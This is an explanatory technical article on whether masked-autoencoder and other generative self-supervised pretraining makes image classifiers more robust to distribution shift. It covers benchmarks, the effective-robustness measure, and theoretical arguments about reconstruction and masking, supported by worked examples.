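# Generative self-supervised pretraining and the robustness of image classifiers

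## What is being compared and how robustness is measured

Generative self-supervised pretraining prepares a neural network for image recognition before it receives any labelled images. Developers withhold part of each training image and have the network predict the missing content, usually as pixel values. This is called "self-supervised" because the withheld content serves as the right answer, so nobody has to label the images. Developers then use labelled images to adapt the network into an image classifier, which performs a task such as naming the main object in a photograph.

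Image classifiers tend to lose accuracy when the images they are given in use differ from their training images. The question is whether generative pretraining reduces that loss more than the usual alternatives do. One alternative is supervised pretraining, which first trains the network on a large labelled dataset. Another is joint-embedding pretraining, which needs no labels and trains the network to produce similar representations for two altered copies of the same image. Contrastive learning is its best-known form.

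Whether the pretraining objective matters and whether its effect survives adaptation are separate questions, because developers build such a classifier in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to compute features, which are properties of an image that a classifier can use. Different pretraining objectives may produce different features. Adaptation then alters the network, sometimes changing every weight (adjustable number) in it. This can erase a difference that pretraining produced or bring out one that was hard to see, and someone who tests only the finished classifier cannot tell these cases apart.

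### Distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between a classifier's training images and its test images. ImageNet, the standard benchmark, has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, and its annotators were instructed to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) gathered the kinds of images this rule excluded. Their test set has 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys, embroideries and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet categories. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network trained on ImageNet, misclassified 7.9% of ordinary photographs from those 200 categories and 63.9% of the renditions. The labels mean the same thing in both tests, since a cartoon lighthouse is still a lighthouse, and only the look of the images differs.

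The network's in-distribution accuracy (on images from the same distribution as the training images) was 92.1%, and its out-of-distribution accuracy (on images from a different distribution) was 36.1%.

Whether a test set counts as shifted depends on the images the network was trained on, including those used in pretraining. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested a network pretrained on about a billion Instagram pictures and found that this pretraining could help on renditions. They did not count the gain as robustness, because Instagram contains many renditions and ImageNet excludes them. The same doubt applies to any comparison in which one network was pretrained on a larger or more varied collection than the other.

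### Patches and tokens

Most of the networks discussed here are vision transformers. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) adapted the transformer from language processing to images with as few changes as possible. The network cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a language model treats a word. A 224 × 224 pixel image cut into 16 × 16 pixel patches gives 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches. Each patch contains 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. A learned linear map turns these values into a vector, called a token, and the network adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. The tokens then pass through a stack of layers (blocks) in which every token can draw information from every other.

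The three standard sizes are ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-H, with about 86, 304 and 632 million weights. ViT-H usually uses 14-pixel patches, so it divides the same image into 256.

This design suits training by prediction because a developer can leave patches out of the sequence. Convolutional networks, which previously dominated image recognition, slide filters over a complete grid of pixels and handle gaps less naturally.

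### The masked autoencoder

The central example of generative pretraining is the masked autoencoder (MAE), which He, Chen and colleagues (2021) presented in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*. An autoencoder uses an encoder to turn an input into an internal representation and a decoder to turn that representation back into the input. MAE makes this task harder by hiding most of the image.

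1. The procedure cuts the image into 196 patches, picks 147 of them (75%) at random, and removes them. Every patch is equally likely to go.
2. The encoder, a vision transformer, processes the 49 visible patches and nothing else. It receives no placeholder for the missing ones.
3. The procedure puts the 49 encoded tokens back in their original places and fills the 147 gaps with copies of a single learned vector, the mask token. It adds position information to all 196, since the gaps would otherwise be indistinguishable.
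4. The decoder, a much smaller transformer, processes the full set of 196 and outputs 768 numbers for each patch, which are its guesses at the pixel values.
5. The procedure measures the squared error on the 147 hidden patches and adjusts the weights of encoder and decoder to reduce it.

If $M$ is the set of hidden patches, $x_i$ the 768 true pixel values of patch $i$, and $\hat{x}_i$ the decoder's prediction, the loss for one image is

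$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M}\frac{1}{768}\,\lVert \hat{x}_i - x_i \rVert^2, \qquad |M| = 147.$$

The sum excludes visible patches. In a common variant, $x_i$ represents normalized pixels, computed by subtracting the patch's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which strengthens local contrast. After pretraining, developers discard the decoder and keep the encoder, which then receives all 196 patches of each image.

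He and colleagues tested several of these choices one at a time with ViT-L. They hide most of the image because neighbouring patches resemble each other, so a network could fill a few gaps by extending nearby lines and textures, without encoding what the picture shows. When they trained only a linear classifier on top of the encoder, accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 73.5% depending on the share of patches hidden. When they retrained the whole network, hiding anywhere from 40% to 80% of the patches worked well. Hiding 75% of the image in large blocks instead of scattered patches lowered the linear classifier's accuracy from 73.5% to 63.9%.

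An encoder that processed mask tokens during pretraining reached 59.6% accuracy with a linear classifier, 14 points less than one that did not. Its pretraining inputs were mostly mask tokens, which real photographs don't contain, so there was a distribution shift between pretraining and use. Leaving mask tokens out also saves computation, because the work of relating every token to every other grows with the square of the number of tokens. For that operation, 49 tokens require a sixteenth of the computation that 196 do.

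MAE is one of several masked image modeling methods, which differ in what they predict for the hidden patches. BEiT, an earlier method, predicts discrete codes that a separately trained network assigns to each patch. Kaiming He and colleagues tried such codes as targets in MAE. After retraining the whole network, they got 85.3% accuracy on ImageNet with the codes and 85.4% with normalized pixels. Other generative methods predict each patch or pixel from those before it in a fixed order, without random masking.

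### Joint-embedding and supervised pretraining

Joint-embedding pretraining makes two altered copies of a photograph, for instance with different crops and colours, and trains the network to give both similar embeddings, the vectors in which it summarizes an image, without reconstructing the photograph. Contrastive methods also push the embeddings of different photographs apart. Most of what the network learns depends on the alterations, because they determine which changes it learns to ignore. If the copies were identical, the network could satisfy the objective without learning anything. He and colleagues cite earlier results in which restricting the alterations to cropping lowered accuracy by 13% for one joint-embedding method, BYOL, and by 28% for another, SimCLR. MAE, by contrast, reached 84.0% after full retraining with no alterations beyond the masking, against 84.9% with its usual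 random crops. A comparison of the two approaches therefore partly measures the effect of training a network to ignore certain changes in crop and colour, which matters a good deal if the test set varies in those same respects.

Supervised pretraining is the older practice. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained vision transformers to predict labels on ImageNet-21k (14 million images in 21,000 categories) or on JFT, a Google collection of 303 million images in 18,000 categories. They then replaced the final layer with a new one for the target categories and continued training on the smaller target dataset. Their results also show that the amount of pretraining data can confound a comparison of objectives. The larger ViT-L did worse than ViT-B when pretrained on ordinary ImageNet alone. The two performed about equally with ImageNet-21k, and the larger models showed their full benefit only with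 JFT.

In the MAE paper, "supervised" instead refers to a vision transformer trained from scratch on the labels of ordinary ImageNet, with no separate pretraining stage. At size ViT-L, this baseline reached 82.6% accuracy and the MAE-pretrained network reached 85.9%. Both used the same images, which is a strength of the comparison, but it gives little evidence of how MAE would compare with a network pretrained on hundreds of millions of labelled pictures.

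### Adapting the network to a task

Researchers adapt a pretrained network in three main ways, which differ in how much of it they allow to change.

Linear probing freezes the pretrained network and trains only a linear classifier on its output. The classifier can only weight and add the features it receives, so probing is the most direct test of what the network learned in pretraining, though it measures only what a linear classifier can use.

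Full fine-tuning starts from the pretrained network and trains every weight on the labelled task, so the weights may end up some way from their pretrained values. Partial fine-tuning freezes the early layers and trains only the last few.

The choice between linear probing and fine-tuning can reverse a ranking. With ViT-L on ImageNet, He and colleagues report 75.8% for MAE under linear probing, against 77.6% for MoCo v3, a contrastive method. After full fine-tuning, MAE led by 85.9% to 84.1%. MAE was already ahead with one trainable layer, and with four it led by 2.6 points. In a shorter MAE run, accuracy rose from 73.5% with a linear probe to 81.0% with one trainable layer and 84.9% with all 24. They interpret this as evidence that MAE's features are strong but tangled, so that a linear classifier cannot use them well but a slightly more flexible one can. These are in-distribution figures,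 but robustness studies may also reach different, equally valid conclusions about generative pretraining depending on whether they use only probing or only fine-tuning.

The protocols also differ in their training recipes. For full fine-tuning, He and colleagues used heavy augmentation, including randomly distorted images and blends of two pictures. For linear probing, they turned most of it off because it hurt results. Augmentation can change robustness by itself. On the renditions described above, Hendrycks and colleagues cut ResNet-50's error from 63.9% to 53.2% with augmentation alone, while pretraining on ten times as much labelled data lowered it only to 62.8%. When a fine-tuned network withstands a shift better than a probed one, the cause may be the training recipe, the weights, or both.

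### The test sets

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separate synthetic shifts, which researchers make by modifying existing images, from natural shifts, which consist of unmodified ones. The main synthetic test is ImageNet-C. To make it, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, took ImageNet's validation images and applied 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather such as snow and fog, and digital damage such as JPEG compression. Some do more harm than others, so the scoring divides a network's errors by those of AlexNet, an early convolutional network. If $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

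$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}.$$

The mean corruption error is the average over the 15 corruptions, expressed as a percentage. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100 by definition. ResNet-50 scored 76.7, but its error on clean images was also far lower, 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%. When Hendrycks and Dietterich measured how much the errors rose above the clean level, they found almost no improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50. Some studies instead report plain average accuracy on the corrupted images, where higher is better, so readers have to check which scale a study uses.

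Four of the natural test sets keep ImageNet's categories and change the images.

ImageNet-R is a collection of renditions, and ImageNet-Sketch covers a narrower range of styles. To build ImageNet-Sketch, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, searched the web for black-and-white sketches of all 1,000 ImageNet categories. They kept 50 images for each category, adding flipped and rotated copies where they had found too few. The sketches lack colour and most texture, leaving mainly the outline. AlexNet classified 12% of the sketches correctly.

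ImageNet-A contains 7,500 ordinary photographs from 200 categories. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, selected them because ResNet-50 misclassified them. For dragonflies, for example, they started with 81,413 pictures, discarded those that ResNet-50 got right or nearly right, and chose 80 from the remaining 8,925. People still classify about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly. Many of the failures occur because classifiers associate backgrounds with particular objects, such as hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds and snow with shovels. Scores on ImageNet-A need careful interpretation because the selection depended on one network. Taori and colleagues found that networks less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet score near chance on ImageNet-A, while above that level each extra point on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A. A gain of 20 or 30 points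 on ImageNet-A may therefore reflect only a small improvement on ImageNet.

ImageNetV2 is a test set designed to differ from the original ImageNet test set as little as possible. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated ImageNet's collection procedure to obtain 10,000 new photographs. The classifiers they tested still lost 11 to 14 points of accuracy, which they attribute to slightly harder images. According to a later analysis cited by Hendrycks and colleagues, most of the drop comes from biases in how the new images were selected, and the remaining drop is 3.6 points.

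ObjectNet shares only 113 categories with ImageNet. According to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021), its images come from crowd workers, with controls on background, rotation and viewpoint. The set therefore tests whether a classifier can recognize an object, such as a chair, outside its usual position and setting.

For test sets with fewer than 1,000 categories, the in-distribution error rate should be measured on the same categories. ResNet-50 misclassifies 7.9% of photographs from the 200 categories in ImageNet-R, but 23.9% of photographs from all 1,000 categories. Its error rate on ImageNet-R's renditions is 63.9%, so comparing that with 23.9% instead of 7.9% would understate the increase in error by 16 percentage points.

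WILDS and DomainNet are collections with training sets of their own, so they test a pretrained network after adaptation to a new task. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled *WILDS* from ten datasets, not all of them images. The ones that matter most for image classification are these:

- iWildCam asks for the animal species in photographs from camera traps, and tests on cameras absent from training.
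- Camelyon17 asks whether a tissue slide shows a tumour, and tests on slides from a different hospital.
- RxRx1 asks which genetic perturbation a cell has undergone, and tests on new experimental batches.
- FMoW asks for the land use in a satellite image, and tests on later years and across world regions.

In some WILDS tasks, the classifier is tested on places that are not in its training set. In others, the training set includes the same places but in different proportions, and the score is the lowest accuracy for any group. The satellite task combines both. In one example from Koh and colleagues, accuracy was 55.3% for the Americas and 32.8% for Africa. They selected datasets in which the shift causes a substantial drop in performance and left out others in which it did not, so WILDS is better evidence of how much realistic shifts can reduce performance than of how often they do.

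*Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2018) describes DomainNet, a dataset of about 0.6 million images of 345 categories in six styles: clipart, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, photographs and sketches. Researchers typically train models on some styles and test them on another.

A good score on one of these test sets is only weak evidence of a good score on the others. Across the networks that Taori and colleagues examined, robustness to corruptions correlated only weakly (r = 0.24) with robustness on ImageNetV2. Hendrycks and colleagues are more optimistic about synthetic tests, since augmentations that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on renditions. But the same augmentations did little for shop fronts photographed in another country, and no method they tried helped on every shift. Any claim that generative pretraining "improves robustness" therefore needs to specify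 the shift.

### Effective robustness

More accurate classifiers usually do better on shifted images too, whatever made them more accurate. So if a new pretraining method raises accuracy on both ImageNet and ImageNet-Sketch, that doesn't by itself show that the method made the classifier more robust. Taori and colleagues illustrate the problem with two hypothetical models. One falls from 80% to 75% accuracy under shift, and the other falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still more accurate on shifted images, but it loses 14 points while the first loses 5.

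Their solution is to ask what accuracy under shift one would expect from a model's ordinary accuracy, and to count only the excess. They took 78 standard models, all trained on ImageNet alone and without any special measure for robustness, and plotted accuracy on the shifted test set against accuracy on the ordinary one. The points lie close to a line. If $\beta(x)$ is the height of that line at in-distribution accuracy $x$, the effective robustness of a model $f$ is

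$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{out}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{in}}(f)\big).$$

A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero, however accurate it is.

As a made-up example, suppose the baseline models follow the line $\beta(x) = 1.4x - 55$, where $x$ and $\beta(x)$ are percentages. Classifier A is trained from scratch, and B and C start from different kinds of pretraining.

| Invented classifier | In-distribution accuracy | Expected under shift | Actual under shift | Effective robustness | Raw gap |
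|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76.0 | 51.4 | 51.4 | 0.0 | 24.6 |
| B | 81.0 | 58.4 | 58.4 | 0.0 | 22.6 |
| C | 76.0 | 51.4 | 55.0 | 3.6 | 21.0 |

B gains 7 points over A under shift but has no effective robustness, because any baseline model with 81% in-distribution accuracy would do as well. C gains only 3.6 points, but the whole gain is effective robustness. Someone choosing a classifier to use would still prefer B, because it gets more of the shifted images right. Effective robustness measures whether pretraining improved accuracy on shifted images beyond what its in-distribution gain would predict.

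For this reason Taori and colleagues pair it with relative robustness, the change in accuracy under shift that an intervention produces: 7 points for B and 3.6 for C. They expect a useful method to improve both measures, because a method could otherwise score well by reducing in-distribution accuracy more than accuracy under shift. The two measures often diverge when labelled data are scarce, as *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) reports.

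In practice the line is straight only after the accuracies are rescaled. Taori and colleagues convert each accuracy $p$ to its logit, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a further point is harder to gain. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) gives a fitted line for average accuracy over the usual ImageNet shifts, with a slope of 0.76 and an intercept of −1.49 on the logit scale. Applied to the MAE paper's figures for ViT-L, it predicts about 42% under shift for the network trained from scratch (82.6% on ImageNet) and about 47% for the MAE-pretrained one (85.9%). An improvement of almost 5 points under shift would therefore be expected from the higher ImageNet accuracy alone. He and colleagues found larger gains than that on some of the test sets, but they reported raw scores and did not correct for the expected improvement.

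One weakness of the measure is that it depends on which models define the baseline. For ImageNet-A, a single line does not fit, so Taori and colleagues fitted one line below ResNet-50's accuracy and another above it. Typical values are also small. On ImageNetV2, the clearest positive cases were between 1 and 2 points, and all were models trained on far more data than ImageNet. With 10,000 test images, sampling error alone can reach 1 point in either direction, so a half-point difference between two pretraining methods is weak evidence that one is more robust.

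Differences in pretraining data also complicate the comparison. Taori and colleagues trained on as little as a thirty-second of ImageNet and found that accuracy fell while effective robustness stayed the same. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) concludes more generally that changing the size of a training set, without changing the kind of images in it, does not affect effective robustness. Changing the kind of images can raise it. So if a network generatively pretrained on a web-scale image collection lies above the line, its position may be due entirely to the collection rather than the pretraining objective. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) adds that the usual calculation relies on a single in-distribution test set, normally ImageNet's, which is poorly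 suited to models whose training images came from elsewhere.

Studies do not all use the term "effective robustness" in the same way. Some use it for the raw gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. By that measure, B in the table is 2 points more robust than A, although both lie exactly on the baseline. Shift sensitivity, a measure used with planted image features, is also a gap, but its out-of-distribution accuracy comes from a linear classifier trained on shifted data. Other studies use "effective robustness" for the slope of a line through a group of models. The slope measures how fast accuracy under shift rises with in-distribution accuracy across the group, so it gives no value for any single classifier, and a group with a steep slope can still lie entirely below the baseline.

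## Theoretical reasons for and against an advantage

### The input-driven argument

A network trained on labels has to learn only enough about each image to predict its label. Suppose that in some training set every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. The ground then predicts the label as well as the animal does, so a network that uses only the ground can have a training loss near zero, and learning the animal too would hardly lower it. If the network is tested on a photograph of a cow on a beach, the only feature it can use is the sand, which is misleading.

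With reconstruction, by contrast, if the network's internal representation leaves out either the animal or the ground, that part of the reconstructed picture comes out wrong and the loss stays high. Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust Is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, call objectives of this kind "input-driven" and supervised ones "target-driven". They hypothesize that input-driven training gives representations that hold up better under distribution shift, which they test with planted shortcuts rather than try to prove. They also count joint-embedding methods as input-driven, so their version of the argument favours both kinds of label-free pretraining over supervised pretraining without ranking the two.

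The argument depends on the representation having room for both features. If it has room for only one, training will keep whichever reduces pixel error more, which may well be the ground.

The advantage also depends on the animal and the ground varying somewhat independently. If the ground completely determined the animal, a decoder could fill in the animal from the ground, and the representation would not need to encode both. For two features of variance 1 with correlation $r$, a linear decoder given one predicts the other with a mean squared error of $1-r^2$. At $r = 0.9$ this is 0.19, so encoding the second feature lowers the error by only about a fifth as much as it would if the two were uncorrelated. Cows differ in pose and colouring even when the grass does not, so encoding these differences still lowers the error. But the gain shrinks as the spurious correlation gets stronger, and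 strong correlations are also the most dangerous for supervised training.

Finally, even when a representation contains both features, the classifier may use either one, because they are still equally predictive in the labelled training images. Shi and colleagues therefore train the final linear classifier on a small number of shifted images, to separate the quality of the representation from the bias of the classifier. Full fine-tuning can also distort the features themselves.

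Pan, Zhou and Yan (2022), in *Towards Understanding Why Mask-Reconstruction Pretraining Helps in Downstream Tasks*, turned a version of the argument into a theorem. In their model, each class has two feature vectors, which might represent a car's wheel and its front. Most images show both features strongly, and the rest show one strongly and the other weakly. The encoder is a two-layer convolutional network and the decoder is linear. They prove that masked pretraining captures every feature of every class, and that each filter in the encoder responds to at most one feature. After fine-tuning, the network classifies both kinds of image correctly with high probability. They contrast this with an earlier result that purely supervised training reaches only about 50% accuracy on images with one strong feature. Which of the two features a supervised network learns depends on its random starting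 weights, and once it has learned one, further training does little to teach it the other.

This supports the input-driven argument, though for a narrower situation than a cow on a beach. The theorem assumes that the pretraining images and the labelled images come from the same distribution. An image may contain features of other classes, but only at reduced strength, with weights that sum to at most 0.4, compared with at least 1 for the main feature. The theorem therefore does not cover a cow on a beach, where the sand associated with camels would appear at full strength. Most of the analysis concerns a variant in which the network predicts another network's features instead of pixels, although Pan and colleagues also analyse MAE.

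### Whether the label causes the image

*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) makes a separate argument that whether unlabelled images can help at all depends on whether the image causes the label or the label causes the image. The paper assumes that the distribution of a cause carries no information about the mechanism that turns the cause into its effect.

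Let $X$ be the image and $Y$ the label. A classifier has to learn $P(Y \mid X)$, while unlabelled images give information only about $P(X)$. If the image causes the label, $P(X)$ is the distribution of the cause and $P(Y \mid X)$ is the mechanism. By assumption, $P(X)$ then contains no information about $P(Y \mid X)$, so Schölkopf and colleagues call additional unlabelled data "pointless" in this case.

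If the label causes the image, the mechanism is $P(X \mid Y)$. Their example is handwriting: a person intends to write a 7, and the intention produces the movement that produces the image. Then

$$P(X) = \sum_y P(X \mid y)\,P(y), \qquad P(Y \mid X) = \frac{P(X \mid Y)\,P(Y)}{P(X)}.$$

When the distribution of images and the labelling rule depend on the same factors, knowledge of one can constrain the other. For instance, if images of digits fall into ten clusters, each cluster probably corresponds to one digit, and a few labels are enough to show which.

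Schölkopf and colleagues say that they prove no theorems. Their evidence is a reanalysis of published results on semi-supervised learning, which combines labelled and unlabelled data. Unlabelled data reduced the error in all seven regression datasets that they classed as anticausal, meaning that the target causes the inputs (p = 0.016). They found no significant improvement in nine causal regression datasets (p = 0.65). They classified the datasets by their own judgement, and there were few of them. *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) extends the distinction to unsupervised and transfer learning, which are closer to pretraining.

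Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018) state in *Generalization in anti-causal learning* that most machine-learning tasks are anticausal. That seems right for tissue slides, where the tumour causes the appearance of the cells. It is less clear for photographs, because an annotator often assigns the label after looking at the image, although the object existed before both the image and the label.

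If image classification is mostly anticausal, pretraining on unlabelled images can in principle help a network find the labelling rule. This is not a reason to prefer generative to joint-embedding pretraining, since both learn from $P(X)$. It also does not guarantee robustness. In the anticausal case, a change in how common the classes are changes $P(Y \mid X)$, as the second formula shows, and images can cluster by background as easily as by object. The causal case is safer in one respect, because the labelling rule should stay the same when the images change, even though unlabelled images cannot help to find it. But a network fitted to limited data may match that rule only where its training images were common.

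For the anticausal case, Schölkopf and colleagues recommend modelling $P(X \mid Y)$ first and deriving the labelling rule from it. Kilbertus and colleagues go further and argue that strong generalization requires checking candidate answers against a causal model, for example by testing whether "cow" would explain the picture. MAE is generative in a different sense, because it models images without labels.

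### What masking may recover

Both arguments so far are about the images as a whole, whereas theories of masking concern which features a network needs to predict one part of an image from another.

*Understanding Masked Autoencoders via Hierarchical Latent Variable Models* (Kong, Ma and colleagues, 2023) starts from a model of how images arise. Latent (unobserved) variables at the top level, such as an object's shape, generate lower-level variables, with some new randomness at each step, and the lowest level generates the pixels. Pixels do not influence each other directly, and every generating step is invertible, so no information is lost.

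Under these assumptions, each mask has a unique smallest set of latent variables that accounts for everything the visible and hidden parts share. Kong and colleagues prove that an ideal MAE encoder recovers this set, up to a one-to-one relabelling. The proof also assumes that the encoder and decoder are invertible in a suitable sense and that the representation has the right number of dimensions.

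The mask therefore determines what the network learns. If the gaps are small enough to fill from nearby texture, the variable shared by the hidden and visible pixels is low-level. If the mask hides a dog's whole ear, the network has to infer the ear from the rest of the dog. But if almost everything is hidden, the few visible pixels may share only low-level variables with the rest. On this theory, both very low and very high mask ratios give low-level representations.

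Kong and colleagues tested this with linear probes on ViT-B encoders that they had pretrained at different mask ratios. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Share of patches hidden | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47.5 | 34.7 | 14.6 | 7.3 |
| 25% | 53.6 | 40.3 | 18.7 | 10.3 |
| 50% | 60.1 | 46.7 | 22.4 | 12.6 |
| 75% | 67.4 | 54.2 | 25.2 | 15.5 |
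| 90% | 63.0 | 49.5 | 19.1 | 10.5 |

Most of the pattern could reflect ImageNet accuracy, which also peaks at 75% masking. Comparing 50% with 90% is more informative, because the encoder pretrained with 90% of the image hidden is about 3 points better on ImageNet and ImageNetV2 but about 3 points worse on renditions and 2 points worse on sketches. Renditions and sketches change texture while keeping shape, so this fits the prediction that extreme masking yields low-level features. However, this is a single comparison between two encoders, and it shows how masking affects MAE but does not compare MAE with other kinds of pretraining.

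High-level variables are also not necessarily robust. A variable for the type of scene, such as pasture or beach, may be as high in the hierarchy as a variable for the animal, and the theorem does not distinguish between them. Kong and colleagues themselves think that random masking has difficulty reaching high-level variables, because it is applied without knowledge of where they are. Contrastive methods use developers' prior knowledge of which alterations leave the object unchanged.

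Zhang, Wang and Wang (2022), in *How Mask Matters*, connect MAE to contrastive learning directly. Consider two photographs of different cars, masked so that the hidden parts look the same. From two different visible parts, the network has to produce the same output, and so it tends to represent the two visible parts similarly. They act as a "positive pair", the name in contrastive learning for two inputs that should get similar embeddings. If $h(x)$ is the network's output for a visible part $x$, and $x^+$ is another visible part that shares a hidden target with $x$, their main result is

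$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MAE}} \;\ge\; -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[h(x)^\top h(x^+)\big] - \varepsilon + \text{const}.$$

A low reconstruction loss thus requires similar outputs for positive pairs. The result assumes that outputs have a fixed length and that some encoder, combined with the decoder, can copy its input with an error of at most $\varepsilon$. Zhang and colleagues consider the second assumption mild, since deep networks copy images well. Copying alone does not give good features. When they pretrained without masking, linear-probe accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet fell from 61.2% to 17.4%.

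From this they derive a bound on classification error and explain the effect of the mask ratio. A higher ratio links more images, because two cars look more alike when only their tyres are visible, but too high a ratio also links images of different classes. Using a simple measure of pixel distance, they estimate that the best ratio is about 70%, close to MAE's 75%. The bound holds for a modified loss, U-MAE, which adds a term that pushes the features of unrelated images apart. They added the term because MAE's features tend to collapse into a few dimensions. It raised linear-probe accuracy on the same subset from 61.2% to 67.5% and left fine-tuned accuracy almost unchanged.

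A later measurement fits the alignment account. Shrivastava, Rameshan and Agnihotri (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders*, applied 100 random masks to the same image and found that MAE's embeddings all pointed in nearly the same direction. However, the theory is about pairs from different images, which they did not test here.

Robustness depends on what links the images. In a training set where nearly all the grass is in pictures of cows, two images that share a patch of grass nearly always share a label as well. Such links keep the classification error low on similar images, but the error need not stay low for cows on beaches. If MAE is a form of contrastive learning, theory gives less reason to expect a large difference in robustness between MAE and other contrastive methods. They still differ in what they pair, since the other methods pair copies of an image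 that differ in crop or colour, while MAE pairs visible parts that fit the same hidden part.

### The variance objection

The main argument against reconstruction is that most of an image's pixel content has little to do with its label. *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2024) starts with the linear autoencoder. When the autoencoder has a limited number of units, its best solution is principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the pixels vary most. Large smooth areas of light and colour dominate those directions, while the details that distinguish one breed of dog from another account for little variance.

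To test this, Balestriero and LeCun filtered the images of TinyImageNet, a small version of ImageNet, before training a classifier on them. The classifier reached 45% accuracy when they kept only the top directions, which explain 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% when they kept only the bottom directions, which explain about 20%. The mismatch between reconstruction and classification grew with image resolution and the number of classes. It was also larger for images with backgrounds, while the two tasks were well aligned for images without them.

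They also found that autoencoders learn the high-variance directions first and the useful ones much later, which may be one reason MAE benefits from very long training. Reconstruction error is a poor measure of progress because the useful directions contribute little to it. Autoencoders with the same error on a ten-class subset of ImageNet ranged from 50% to almost 90% in classification accuracy.

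For large networks, this objection is compatible with the input-driven argument. Balestriero and LeCun accept that an autoencoder with enough capacity will eventually encode the useful features along with everything else, but they add that the necessary capacity grows with image resolution and background complexity. So the disagreement is about whether practical networks have enough capacity and train for long enough.

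Balestriero and LeCun also prove that, in the linear case, adding Gaussian noise of equal strength to every pixel does not help with any classification task. They show that masking can align reconstruction more closely with classification, but how much it helps depends on the dataset and the size of the masked patches. On a dataset of handwritten digits, most forms of masking did harm.

### A worked example with two patches

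A small linear example shows both why masking helps and where the help ends. Patch 1 contains two numbers, $n_1$ and $s$, and patch 2 contains $n_2$ and $s$. The noise values $n_1$ and $n_2$ are independent and have variance 100. The signal $s$ is the same in both patches and has variance 1. All means are zero. For the full image $(n_1, s, n_2, s)$ the covariance matrix is

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 100 & 0 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 1\\ 0 & 0 & 100 & 0\\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

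with eigenvalues 100, 100, 2 and 0. The eigenvalue 2 belongs to the signal, which appears twice.

A plain linear autoencoder with two units keeps the two directions of largest variance, $n_1$ and $n_2$. It loses both copies of $s$, for an error of 2, whereas replacing one noise value with the signal would raise the error to 100. The best two-unit autoencoder therefore encodes only noise. Adding a third unit would let it encode the signal too and bring the error to zero, so the failure depends on limited capacity.

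Now let the network see only patch 1 and predict patch 2. The best linear prediction multiplies patch 1 by the covariance between the patches times the inverse covariance of patch 1:

$$\begin{pmatrix} \hat n_2 \\ \hat s \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 100 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} n_1 \\ s \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ s \end{pmatrix}.$$

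The prediction uses only the signal, because $n_1$ contains no information about patch 2. One unit is enough, since a second could not lower the error, and even a slight penalty on large weights would set the second unit's weights to zero. This representation is the useful one, even though its remaining error is 100, fifty times that of the plain autoencoder.

The general rule is in Medina Moreira, Bardone and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Hidden Advantage of Mask Resampling*. For a linear autoencoder with one unit that encodes the direction $r$, the leading term in the reduction of the loss is proportional to

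$$r^\top \Sigma\, r \ \ \text{(plain)}, \qquad \rho(1-\rho)\; r^\top(\Sigma - \operatorname{diag}\Sigma)\, r \ \ \text{(masked)},$$

where $\rho$ is the share of hidden coordinates. Masking removes the diagonal of the covariance matrix, which contains each coordinate's own variance, and leaves only the correlations between coordinates. In the example, plain reconstruction gives 100 for a noise direction and 2 for the signal. Masking half the coordinates gives 0 and 0.25.

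Medina Moreira and colleagues study high-dimensional data containing one shared signal plus independent noise that is stronger in some coordinates than in others. They prove that, under suitable conditions on the noise, masked linear reconstruction finds the signal once the number of samples is a large enough multiple of the number of dimensions, while PCA fails at any fixed multiple. If the noise is equally strong everywhere, they predict no advantage for masking. They also predict that drawing a new mask each time an image comes up, as MAE does, reduces the number of images needed. By their formula for weak signals, using a single fixed mask per image at a 75% masking ratio would require about 2.7 times as many images.

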